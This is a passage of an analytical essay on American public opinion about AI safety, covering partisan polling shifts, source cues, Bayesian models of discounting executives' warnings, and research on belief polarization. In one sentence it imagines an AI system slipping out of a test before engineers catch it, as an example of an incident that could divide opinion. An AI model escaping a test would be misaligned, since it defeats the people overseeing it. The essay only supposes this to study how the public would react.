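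That gap may partly reflect what people think of the current government. Republicans who like President Trump have a reason to say his administration has done enough, and Democrats who dislike him have a reason to disagree. The gap is smaller when the question is not about the government. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15–16, 80 percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans prioritized safety over innovation. Only 18 percent of Republicans chose innovation. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) also describes strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and a government-designed test of developers' systems.

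Trust in the government to regulate AI has changed sides along with concern. Anderson and Bishop report that in Pew's March 2025 survey of 3,605 adults, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the US to regulate AI effectively. For the European Union, the figures were 33 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats, so Democrats trusted the EU more than their own country. Most Republicans (81 percent) and Democrats (73 percent) distrusted China.

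*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) used a question similar to one Pew had asked before the change of president. In 2024, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. In February 2026 the figures were 61 percent of Republicans and 74 percent of Democrats. This is a problem for advocates of federal rules, because Democrats want regulation more than Republicans do but have less confidence in the people who would carry it out. That could push Democrats toward state laws or outright bans.

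Competition with China divides the parties more clearly than safety does. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats said it was extremely or very important for the US to lead the world in developing AI. Another 14 percent of Republicans and 29 percent of Democrats said it was not too important or not at all important. Age divided respondents more than party did, with 56 percent of people aged 65 and over calling US leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30.

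*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a September 2026 Politico poll in which 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But respondents were split on whether slowing down and potentially falling behind was an acceptable way to reduce that risk. Many, particularly Trump voters, prioritized keeping a lead over countries such as China. These voters accept much of the safety argument but doubt the remedy, perhaps because they expect a rival to build the dangerous system anyway.

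Other polls have found more support for caution. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten registered voters in a December 2025 Fox News poll, with "majorities across the board," preferred careful development to rapid development aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. Fox did not say that careful development would lose the US its lead. Politico's question mentioned falling behind, and support for caution was weaker. The prospect of falling behind is not the whole explanation, however. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) describes an April 2026 survey in which most voters preferred stricter rules even if the US might lose its lead. "Stricter rules" may sound less drastic than "slowing down." A safety advocate who proposes testing requirements can therefore expect more Republican support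 than one who proposes a pause, although no poll put both proposals to the same voters.

The next table applies the measure of sorting from the start of this section to these questions. The last column is approximate because it treats the two groups as equal in size.

| Question | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Variation due to party (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew, June 2026) | 56 | 49 | 0.5 |
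| Safety matters more than innovation (*Trump and AI*, September 2026) | 80 | 73 | 0.7 |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI (Pew, February 2026) | 74 | 61 | 1.9 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov, 2026; liberals and conservatives) | 61 | 44 | 2.9 |
| US leadership in AI extremely or very important (Pew, June 2026) | 34 | 54 | 4.1 |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov, September 2026) | 53 | 29 | 6.0 |
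| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg, February–March 2026) | 77 | 53 | 6.3 |

On every question, at least nine-tenths of the disagreement is among people who share a party or an ideology, so party is a poor predictor of what an individual American thinks about AI, even where the percentage gap between the parties looks wide.

### Ideology and perceived risk

People on the left and right could disagree about regulation because their principles differ or because they see different amounts of danger. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) examined both explanations in a study of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. In its conjoint experiment, run in December 2025, respondents compared pairs of invented proposals whose features varied. A proposal could put safety or innovation first, give authority to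 governments or to technology companies, and work nationally or internationally. Comparing how often people chose proposals with and without a feature gives an estimate of how much that feature mattered.

Respondents chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. That was about four times the effect of who held authority or whether the rules were international. The preference for safety was especially strong in the UK, Germany and the US. It was also stronger among people who saw AI as risky, thought its effects unpredictable or expected it to affect them personally. Whether respondents placed themselves on the left or the right made no difference.

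Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. People who saw a high risk from AI and people who knew more about it agreed more strongly. Political ideology and trust in government did not predict people's answers.

This is good evidence that wanting safe AI isn't a left-wing position in itself, but weaker evidence about American parties. The test of ideology pooled seven countries, and "left" does not mean the same thing in China as in the US. The samples came from a commercial panel that matched national quotas for age, gender and education. The statistical model included perceived risk alongside ideology as a predictor of support for regulation, so if ideology affects how much risk people see, the estimate for ideology leaves out that part of its influence.

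Suppose that, whatever their politics, 80 percent of people who fear AI could end humanity want more regulation, as do 50 percent of everyone else. YouGov found this fear among 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives, so about 68 percent of liberals and 63 percent of conservatives would want more regulation. The 5-point gap would come entirely from the difference in fear, and a model that held fear constant would show no effect of ideology. Lundgren and Tallberg's result is therefore compatible with sorting. If liberals became more afraid because their political side did, ideology would still be the underlying cause.

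Political leaning mattered more in a German study. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analyzed telephone interviews with 1,506 people aged 14 and over from June 2023, using a Bayesian network to model how their answers depended on one another. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on whether people thought existing policy was adequate and on their political alignment. The beliefs of people who saw AI mainly as a risk were more structured by ideology than the beliefs of those who saw it mainly as an opportunity.

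One of their measures was the Sobol index, Var(E(*Y*|*X*))/Var(*Y*), which gives the share of the variation in one answer, *Y*, that another answer, *X*, accounts for. It is the same ratio as the measure of sorting used above. But Cremaschi and colleagues assumed that political preference could influence opinions about AI and not the reverse, so their diagram allowed arrows in only that direction. That is reasonable for most people in 2023, who had chosen a party long before they had a view on AI, but it means the study could not detect anyone whose fear of AI changed their vote.

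An American study by Clearer Thinking, an organization that studies reasoning and decision-making, measured how much people worried about 16 possible problems with AI. Political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern, though conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. All the personal characteristics together explained only 8 percent of the variation. According to Travis M.'s technical report on the study, the data date from October 2025, a few months after Pew found the parties equally concerned. One would expect a null result while the parties' levels of concern were crossing, and the same study might find a difference in late 2026.

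### Why the parties changed places

After 2023, Republicans became less worried about AI while Democrats became more worried. An obvious possible explanation is Donald Trump's support for AI. He returned to the White House in January 2025 and has said the US "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world." Republicans may have relaxed because their leader favored AI, and Democrats may have grown suspicious for the same reason.

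The best evidence that the change of administration affected partisan opinion is the reversal in confidence about government regulation. Democrats' lack of confidence rose by 20 points between 2024 and 2026, and there is little else to explain such a jump. Trump's effect on how people feel about AI itself is harder to show. Democratic concern had already risen from 31 to 46 percent by 2023, when Joe Biden was president, so Trump's second term cannot explain 15 points of the 25-point rise since 2021. Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026), an article on a yearly Harris Poll survey of corporate reputations, suggests only that Trump may have reassured his own party.

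Republican voters also do not follow Trump closely on AI. In *Trump and AI*, 77 percent of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40 percent approved of his AI policy and 42 percent were not sure. Republicans were more likely to think he prioritized innovation (42 percent) than safety (28 percent), but they overwhelmingly chose safety themselves. They also hear opposition to AI from their own side, including from Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, who has "all but declared war on AI" for economic, political and religious reasons (Fortune, 2025). Trump may have made Republicans less worried about AI, but he has not persuaded most of them to share his priorities.

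Some evidence also supports anger at technology companies as an explanation. Gottfried and colleagues found that about six in ten people in each party lacked confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly in 2024. In 2026 the share was 65 percent among Democrats and 53 percent among Republicans. In the reputation survey, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, and the gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. John Gerzema, the chief executive of The Harris Poll, said the firms, except Anthropic, had "all shifted to the right."

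Anthropic was an exception, with a gap of only 1 point. Earlier in 2026 it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If Democrats had simply turned against AI companies, Anthropic should have lost their confidence too. The pattern makes more sense if people judge the companies partly by their relations with Trump. But one company cannot settle the matter, and many respondents may have had no firm opinion of Anthropic, since only 6 percent of adults used its chatbot Claude in February 2026, against 44 percent who used ChatGPT. Fear of AI may also have caused the loss of confidence in the companies, rather than resulted from it.

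Democrats are consistently more worried than Republicans about AI's effect on work. In the Harris survey, 40 percent of Democrats and 32 percent of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages. AM 1460 The Answer's *70% of Americans 'concerned' AI will take jobs* reports a poll in which 41 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans were very concerned about AI taking their jobs. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans, the figures were 61 and 47 percent, according to da Costa's *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*.

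Democrats also use AI more at work, which may give them a closer view of what it can replace. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, found that 27.8 percent of Democrats and 22.5 percent of Republicans used it at least weekly in the last quarter of 2025. The kinds of jobs each party's members hold cannot alone explain the reversal, because the two groups did not swap occupations after 2023. But the threat to those jobs may have changed as AI got better at office work and programming. This explanation is plausible, but these polls recorded each party's job fears only once, and the gap in those fears could as easily be a result of Democrats' general worry about AI as a cause of it.

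Axios also suggests that the shift reflects the anxieties of young people, who lean left, but this can explain very little of the 2026 gap. Pew Research Center found that 55 percent of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited, only about 4 points more than among older adults. Even if the share of under-30s were 10 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, age would account for less than half a point of the 7-point gap between the parties.

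Data centers are the least promising explanation for the split. Resentment of them may well have raised concern about AI across the country. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) covers a poll by AP-NORC and the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago, which found that concern about AI's environmental impact had grown over the previous year. But majorities of both parties oppose having a data center nearby. A shared grievance cannot explain why one party became more worried and the other less, and if anything it should have slowed the divergence.

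Partisan sorting could go further if the parties took clearer positions, since people who do not know where their party stands on AI can hardly be taking their opinions from it. In July 2026, Pew Research Center found that 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. Polls also gave conflicting results on which party voters preferred on the issue. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported on September 15 that Republicans had a small lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage.

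## How distrust of the speaker changes the reception of a risk argument

Sorting by party hurts safety advocates only if listeners discount an argument because of the speaker's side. The second premise of the squeeze claim is that they do, because people judge safety arguments by the camp that seems to be making them.

Many well-known warnings about AI come from people the public distrusts. In early 2026, most Democrats and most Republicans lacked confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly. Millman (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, describes distrust of Big Tech across party lines. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that people most trust independent experts outside the government and the AI industry to regulate AI. In the same October poll, 66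 percent wanted more regulation, up 6 points from December 2025, and so did 61 percent of Republicans. Many people therefore want the regulation a safety-minded executive asks for but would still distrust the executive.

A listener might use the speaker's identity as a shortcut for judging the argument, defend the opinions of their own group, or suspect that the speaker has something to gain. Each of these reactions calls for a different remedy.

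### Shortcuts and group loyalty

A source cue is information about who makes or backs an argument, and people often use it to save effort. For example, a voter who has no time to read a bill to license AI developers might learn that most senators from her party support it. She usually agrees with them, so she infers that she would like the bill if she studied it, and tells a pollster that she supports it. *Does Issue Importance Attenuate Partisan Cue-Taking?* reviews evidence that people behave this way. Hill and Huber (2019) found that people who learned how each party had voted in Congress moved their own positions toward their party's. Cohen (2003) found that people are largely unaware of their group's influence on them.

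Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that when an issue becomes a sign of group membership, as climate change did in the US, people use their reasoning to protect their place in the group. He calls this identity-protective cognition. One person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, so a mistaken opinion does that person almost no harm, while disagreeing with friends or relatives may do a great deal. People therefore search for flaws in unwelcome evidence and accept welcome evidence quickly. *Analytic Thinking and Political Orientation in the Corona Crisis* explains that, under this theory, the best reasoners should be the most polarized, because they are the best at defending what their group already believes.

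Kahan and colleagues tested whether people underrate the danger of climate change because they don't understand the science. If so, worry should rise with science literacy and numeracy, or skill with numbers, but *Numeracy and COVID-19* recounts that it fell slightly. *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States* reports that the more numerate Democrats saw more risk than other Democrats, while the more numerate Republicans saw less risk than other Republicans. If views on AI followed the same pattern, a clearer explanation of how people might lose control of it would push knowledgeable listeners further apart. Advocates would then need speakers whom each group counts as its own.

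It isn't clear that opinion on AI will go that way. *Beliefs About COVID-19* argues that the research on identity-protective cognition covers only a small number of issues, though Kahan's group also ran an experiment on nanotechnology, which few people knew about. *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy* found that people who knew more were also more divided about immigration, but notes that other explanations are possible, such as that people who know more about an issue may simply know better what their side thinks.

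A recent experiment supports the shortcut explanation. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) reports that, in a study by Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, people who received clear information about a policy relied less on party cues. Encouraging people to think harder made no measurable difference. This is what we would expect if voters use party as a substitute for information, whereas Kahan's theory suggests that harder thinking would make partisans more loyal.

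### A speaker with something to gain

A listener who belongs to no camp can still have a good reason to discount a warning. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, shows how large the discount should be:

odds after = likelihood ratio × odds before

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the new evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of that evidence if the claim is false.

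Suppose a listener gives a probability of 0.2, or odds of 0.25, to the claim that advanced AI could escape human control. Then the head of an AI company says publicly that it could. If the listener thinks the executive is four times as likely to say this when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds rise to 1 and the probability to 0.5. If the listener thinks the executive would say it just as readily either way, the probability stays at 0.2. If the listener thinks the executive is half as likely to say it when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds fall to 0.125 and the probability to about 0.11.

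The last case looks perverse, but it only takes a particular view of executives. Say that a sincere executive would issue the warning with probability 0.75 if AI could escape control and 0.10 if it couldn't. A self-serving executive would warn with probability 0.20 if the danger were real, because it might bring in regulators, and 0.40 if it weren't, because a frightening product sounds impressive. If *t* is the listener's probability that the executive is sincere, the likelihood ratio is

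(0.75*t* + 0.20(1 − *t*)) / (0.10*t* + 0.40(1 − *t*)).

The table shows how the same warning affects listeners who all start at 0.2.

| Probability that the speaker is sincere | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.32 |
| 0.24 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.11 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever listeners think a self-serving speaker would be more likely to give a false warning than a true one. With these numbers, a listener's belief falls only if their trust in the speaker is below about 0.24. Above that level, the warning makes them more worried.

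A warning also changes how much listeners trust the speaker. A listener who starts with a trust of 0.80 and gives the danger a probability of 0.2 lowers that trust to 0.72 after the warning, because false alarms mostly come from self-serving executives. If the listener had instead given the danger a probability of 0.8, trust would rise to 0.91. Executives who warn about AI therefore gain credibility with people who already agree and lose it with people who don't, even if nobody is loyal to a camp.

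Speakers can counter this distrust by saying something that a self-serving speaker would avoid, such as asking for a law that would cost their company money. Suppose a self-serving executive would ask for such a law only 2 percent of the time, whether or not the danger is real, and a sincere one would ask for it as readily as they would give the original warning. Then even the listener with a trust of 0.24 raises their estimate of the probability of danger from 0.2 to about 0.55.

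Republicans now think better of most AI companies than Democrats do. By this calculation, an executive's warning should move Republicans more, all else being equal, even though Democrats are more worried about AI.

### When the same evidence drives people apart

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) examines when two sensible people can see the same evidence and become more certain of opposite conclusions. In one example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice concludes that Smith is the better player because she thinks Smith is playing white, while Bob concludes that Jones is better because he thinks Smith is playing black.

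Jern and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the evidence depends only on whether a claim is true, and two people agree on how it depends on that, then the evidence must move both of them in the same direction, however far apart they start. They can move in opposite directions only if something else also affects the evidence and they have different beliefs about it. In the chess game, that other factor is who plays white. For a warning about AI, it could be the speaker's motive.

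In an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other finding that it does not. Supporters became more confident that it deters crime and opponents became less confident, which many psychologists took as clearly irrational. Jern and colleagues offered another explanation. Suppose Alice gives deterrence a probability of 0.8 but thinks most experts probably disagree with her. She also thinks a study finds the truth 90 percent of the time if the experts' consensus is right, but only half the time if it is wrong, because researchers are biased toward the consensus. Two conflicting studies are then more probable if the experts are wrong, so her belief rises from 0.8 to about 0.88. Bob, whose beliefs are the reverse of hers, falls from 0.2 to about 0.12.

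The same logic may apply to accidents. Plous (1991) gave supporters and opponents of nuclear power identical descriptions of a real breakdown that operators had safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power is safe, and opponents that it is unsafe. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters expected breakdowns and judged a plant by whether it contained them, while opponents took any breakdown as a sign of danger. If an AI system slipped out of a test and engineers caught it within minutes, the incident could divide people in the same way.

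Such disagreements may not be common. When Jern and colleagues filled their models with random probabilities, two people's beliefs diverged in 5 to 12 percent of trials, depending on the model. Real people's beliefs aren't random, so this is a rough guide at best. Jern and colleagues also argued only that the results of the older experiments could not rule out this kind of reasoning, not that participants had used it.

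The philosopher Kevin Dorst thinks such models leave out an important part of polarization, which is that people can often predict which way their own opinions will move. Someone who takes a job among AI enthusiasts, for example, can reasonably expect to become less worried about AI. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst explains that the standard Bayesian assumptions rule out such predictions, even for people who trust different sources from their neighbors, because a person's current opinion must equal their best estimate of their future opinion. His *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* makes the same point about people who sort themselves by ideology. Dorst thinks predictable polarization can still be rational, but only if one gives up some of the standard assumptions.

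Dorst's point suggests a way to tell rational discounting from group loyalty. In the example above, the listener who is sure that the executive is self-serving lowers their estimate of the risk from 0.2 to 0.11 after a warning. That listener must raise it to 0.25 if the executive stays silent, so that the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probability, is still 0.2. A listener who becomes less worried whether or not executives warn is defending a conclusion rather than following Bayes' rule.

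### Party cues and arguments

Most experiments on how the source of a political message affects its reception concern parties, and their results conflict on whether party loyalty stops people from weighing arguments. In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) ran two survey experiments, on offshore drilling and on the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who had come to the US as children. Participants read strong and weak arguments for and against, and learned which party backed which side. Some also read that the parties were far apart on the issue, and others that they were fairly close. Participants tended to side with the stronger argument when the parties seemed close, but when the parties seemed far apart, they followed their own party even if its argument was weak, and they became more confident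 in their opinions.

On this evidence, safety arguments would suffer most once the parties openly fought over AI. They had not clearly done so by the summer of 2026. *How New Issues Become Polarized* found broad bipartisan support for early AI policy among US legislators and attributed it partly to the lack of established partisan cues. Partisan cues also tend to have less influence when they conflict, as they did among Republicans when Donald Trump promoted AI and Steve Bannon attacked it.

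The political scientist Alexander Coppock is more hopeful in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022). He reanalyzed many survey experiments and found that information usually moves opposing groups in the same direction by similar, small amounts, and that part of the change lasts. If supporters of a policy start at 70 on some scale and opponents at 30, a good argument might move them to 73 and 33. They disagree as much as before, but both are closer to the argument's conclusion.

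Coppock's finding concerns information, and endorsements may work differently. *Endorsements vs. information* reports tests of messages about vaccines and masks, conducted with health authorities during the COVID-19 pandemic. Partisan endorsements often reduced people's intention to get vaccinated, and an endorsement from Trump widened the gap between the parties. Expert guidance and nonpartisan information often helped and rarely polarized people.

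The largest direct test separated a party leader's position from the argument against it. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, used 24 policy issues and 48 messages. In September 2021 they surveyed more than 5,000 people who had voted for Trump or Joe Biden in 2020. On each issue, a respondent saw their own leader's position, an argument against that position, both, or neither, and then rated a policy on a seven-point scale. The design fits a simple equation:

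rating = *a* + *b* × cue + *c* × argument + *d* × cue × argument

Here cue and argument each equal 1 if the respondent saw them and 0 otherwise. *b* is the effect of the leader's position, *c* is the effect of the argument, and *d* is the extra effect of seeing both. If partisans ignored arguments that their leader rejected, *d* would cancel *c*. Tappin and colleagues found no evidence of this. For example, some Trump voters read that waterboarding rarely produces reliable intelligence. The argument moved them by a similar amount whether or not they had just learned that Trump supports waterboarding.

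A party leader's position often moved partisans more than an opposing argument did. A partisan who saw both could therefore end up closer to the leader's position than one who saw neither, even though the argument had worked. If Trump opposed a limit on AI, for instance, a safety argument would still persuade some Republicans, but Republican support for the limit could fall overall.

Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reran the analysis with further checks and reached the same result. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's experiment covers far more issues than Druckman's, so it deserves more weight, but it does not rule out the premise. MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023) notes that respondents saw the leaders' positions without the justifications and talking points that partisan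 media usually supply. The experiment also did not vary who made the argument, and a Republican who accepts an unsigned paragraph might reject it from a Democrat.

*Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* describes an experiment on solar geoengineering, which means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight. The experiment compared the effect of hearing from someone in one's own party with that of hearing from someone in the other party.

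| Rating from 0 to 10 | Messenger from the other party | Messenger from own party | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans' trust in the messenger | 3.04 | 4.07 | 1.03 |
| Republicans' support for geoengineering | 3.48 | 3.85 | 0.37 |
| Democrats' trust in the messenger | 4.51 | 5.77 | 1.26 |
| Democrats' support for geoengineering | 5.54 | 5.95 | 0.41 |

In both parties, the messenger's affiliation affected trust about three times as much as it affected support for geoengineering. Like AI, geoengineering is a powerful technology that many people know little about, so this is some of the best evidence on how a speaker's party would affect the reception of a safety argument. If the result carries over, people would trust a speaker from the opposing party a good deal less, but their support would fall by only about 0.4 points out of 10.

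*Is it the Message or the Messenger?* (Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst, 2023) compared how people responded to immigration speeches by Donald Trump and Barack Obama with how they responded to versions read by an actor. The leader's identity added to the effect of the words mainly when a leader gave an unexpected message to members of their own party. A Republican leader who called for strict limits on AI might therefore sway Republicans more than a safety researcher could with the same speech.

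The effects of party cues can outlast the survey that delivers them. Tappin and Hewitt, in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, showed US adults party cues on five issues and found that about half of the effect on their opinions remained three days later. Three days is short compared with a political campaign, though, and cues are weaker outside the laboratory. *Real News, Weak Party Cues*, a summary of a 2025 study by Rasmus Skytte, reports that the cues in actual news coverage barely changed most people's policy views.

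### Warnings about AI

Experiments on arguments about AI risk have mostly varied the message rather than the speaker. Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments in 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons.

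Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the groups would read similar prose. One group read five items about existential risk, another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely those outcomes were and how large their impact would be. The table shows the difference between the existential-risk group and the control group. An asterisk marks results that were still statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

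| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

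Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it, by about a sixteenth of the range of the five-point scale. The only sign of distraction was the drop of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (*P* = 0.051) and did not reappear in the larger June study. Participants in every group still rated existential harm as less likely than immediate harm.

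Hoes and Gilardi's result removes one reason for people who worry about current harms to resent safety advocates, as far as ordinary readers are concerned. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that talk of extinction could still draw away funding, expertise or regulators' attention. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions just after people read the headlines and reported no follow-up, so the effect may have faded within days. They also did not vary the speaker. For the squeeze claim, their result mainly shows that a warning about extinction, written like ordinary news, does not backfire on average.

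A warning can change people's beliefs without making them act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that existential risk was the weakest theme and that jobs and children were the strongest. It gives three reasons: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and a story about extinction contains little about their own lives. None of these reasons involves distrust. When a listener dismisses a warning about extinction, an advocate may blame the split between AI enthusiasts and opponents for a reaction that any speaker would have gotten.

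Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) suggests that citing a real incident might make such a warning more believable. The firm ran focus groups and dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. It planned to begin with people's current concerns about AI, use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risks, and then argue for regulation. But participants found catastrophic risks plausible only after the researchers added a real case of harm involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. For listeners who distrust AI companies, an incident has an advantage over a prediction because other people can check whether it happened.

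However, the second round of tests also used a script that admitted how much AI risk sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not account for all of the improvement. Participants responded with references to *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*, and the script may have prompted those too. A few focus groups cannot show which change mattered. Plous's experiment is another reason for caution, since people who trust AI companies could take a contained incident as good news.

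Longer arguments have had sympathetic audiences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers a Harvard talk in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The event included a two-sided conversation and audience questions. Among the 89 people who answered surveys both before and after, the median estimate afterward was a 70 percent chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, and 96 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. But people who choose to attend a talk on human extinction are not a typical audience, and there was no comparison group. The results show that some listeners accept the safety position in full, but not how many the talk persuaded.

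People have also taken arguments against regulation seriously and still supported it. University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey in which majorities of both parties were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but favored five proposals in Congress to regulate AI. This was weeks after the White House released a plan opposing such rules. Many Republicans evidently weighed the argument and reached a different conclusion from their party's leader, as Tappin and colleagues would expect.

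Fewer studies bear on who speaks about AI or who writes the rules. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that voters agreed more with statements about AI by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one by the investor Marc Andreessen. The institute argues against speeding up AI, and Toscano and Stone (2026) wrote its research brief on the survey, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*. Each statement had its own wording, so voters may have preferred the Pope's statement to Andreessen's because of its content, not its speaker. To test the speaker's effect, a survey would need to attribute the same sentence to both.

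In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment, who held authority over a proposed AI rule mattered much less than whether the rule put safety first. But respondents knew only that a government or a company was responsible, and a named company or president might have provoked a stronger reaction.

University at Albany's *Partisan Ties Shape How Voters View Campaign AI* (2026) describes research by Seulki Lee-Geiller, who found that voters' views of AI in election campaigns change with the party they believe is using it. Those views concern a party's conduct, though, and a voter who thinks the other party will misuse AI may still listen to its arguments for regulating the technology.

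### How much of the premise survives

The speaker's identity matters, but the evidence does not show that it decides whether people listen. In the geoengineering experiment, the speaker's identity affected trust much more than opinions about the technology. In Tappin and colleagues' experiment, leaders' positions influenced partisans, but partisans still responded to the other side's arguments. Opinion could become more rigid if the parties took opposing positions on AI, as Druckman and colleagues found for drilling and immigration.

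The premise is strongest for the executives of AI companies. A listener who suspects their motives can rationally ignore their warnings, or even take them as a sign that the danger is exaggerated. But both enthusiasts and opponents can distrust a speaker with a stake in the industry, and that distrust would not extend to a scientist without one. The squeeze claim holds only if listeners reject the scientist too.

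One experiment could settle most of this. Researchers would write a short argument that AI may become powerful enough to escape human control and that governments should therefore limit it. Some participants would read the same words attributed to an AI executive, an independent scientist, a prominent critic of the industry, a Republican senator, a Democratic senator or nobody. Other participants would read a reassuring message from the same speakers, to test whether people who discount an executive's warning become more worried when the executive says all is well. Control groups would see only a speaker's name, or nothing.

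Before hearing the argument, participants would say how powerful they expect AI to become and whether they want it constrained, so that researchers could place them on the grid. Afterward they would answer the same questions again, rate their trust in the speaker, and estimate how likely the speaker would be to make the same claim if it were false. Researchers would use that estimate to calculate each person's likelihood ratio and the change in belief that Bayes' rule predicts. A follow-up survey a month later would show which changes lasted.

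Such an experiment would need many participants. Suppose an argument moves opinion by 0.2 standard deviations when a trusted speaker makes it and by 0.1 when a distrusted speaker does. Comparing these effects takes four groups, one that receives the argument and one that doesn't for each speaker. With *n* people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the effects is 2/√*n* standard deviations. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1, that difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, so *n* is (2 × 2.8/0.1)², or about 3,100. The experiment would need roughly 12,500 people to test only two speakers, more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for all three of their studies.

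## Why critics and enthusiasts reject safety arguments

The third premise of the squeeze claim is that each camp assigns the safety position to the other side, as some well-known writers have done. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen described a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and listed names it had gone by, including "existential risk," "tech ethics" and "de-growth." He put researchers who fear losing control of AI in the same group as activists who want a smaller economy. The linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna put those researchers in Andreessen's group instead. In a KQED interview about their book *The AI Con* (2025), they explained why they see AI's boosters and doomers as flip sides of the same coin.

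But people can also reject an argument because they think it is weak. If the objections are good, people would raise them even if nobody belonged to a camp, and the claim that safety arguments are squeezed between the two camps would be based on mistaking ordinary disagreement for polarization.

### The hype objection

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" in a February 2021 essay to describe criticism that accepts a seller's boasts about a technology but presents them as dangers. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode with Vinsel, applied the idea to claims that AI could end humanity. The idea also appealed to people who like AI, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who called Vinsel's essay excellent on Twitter (LeCun, 2023).

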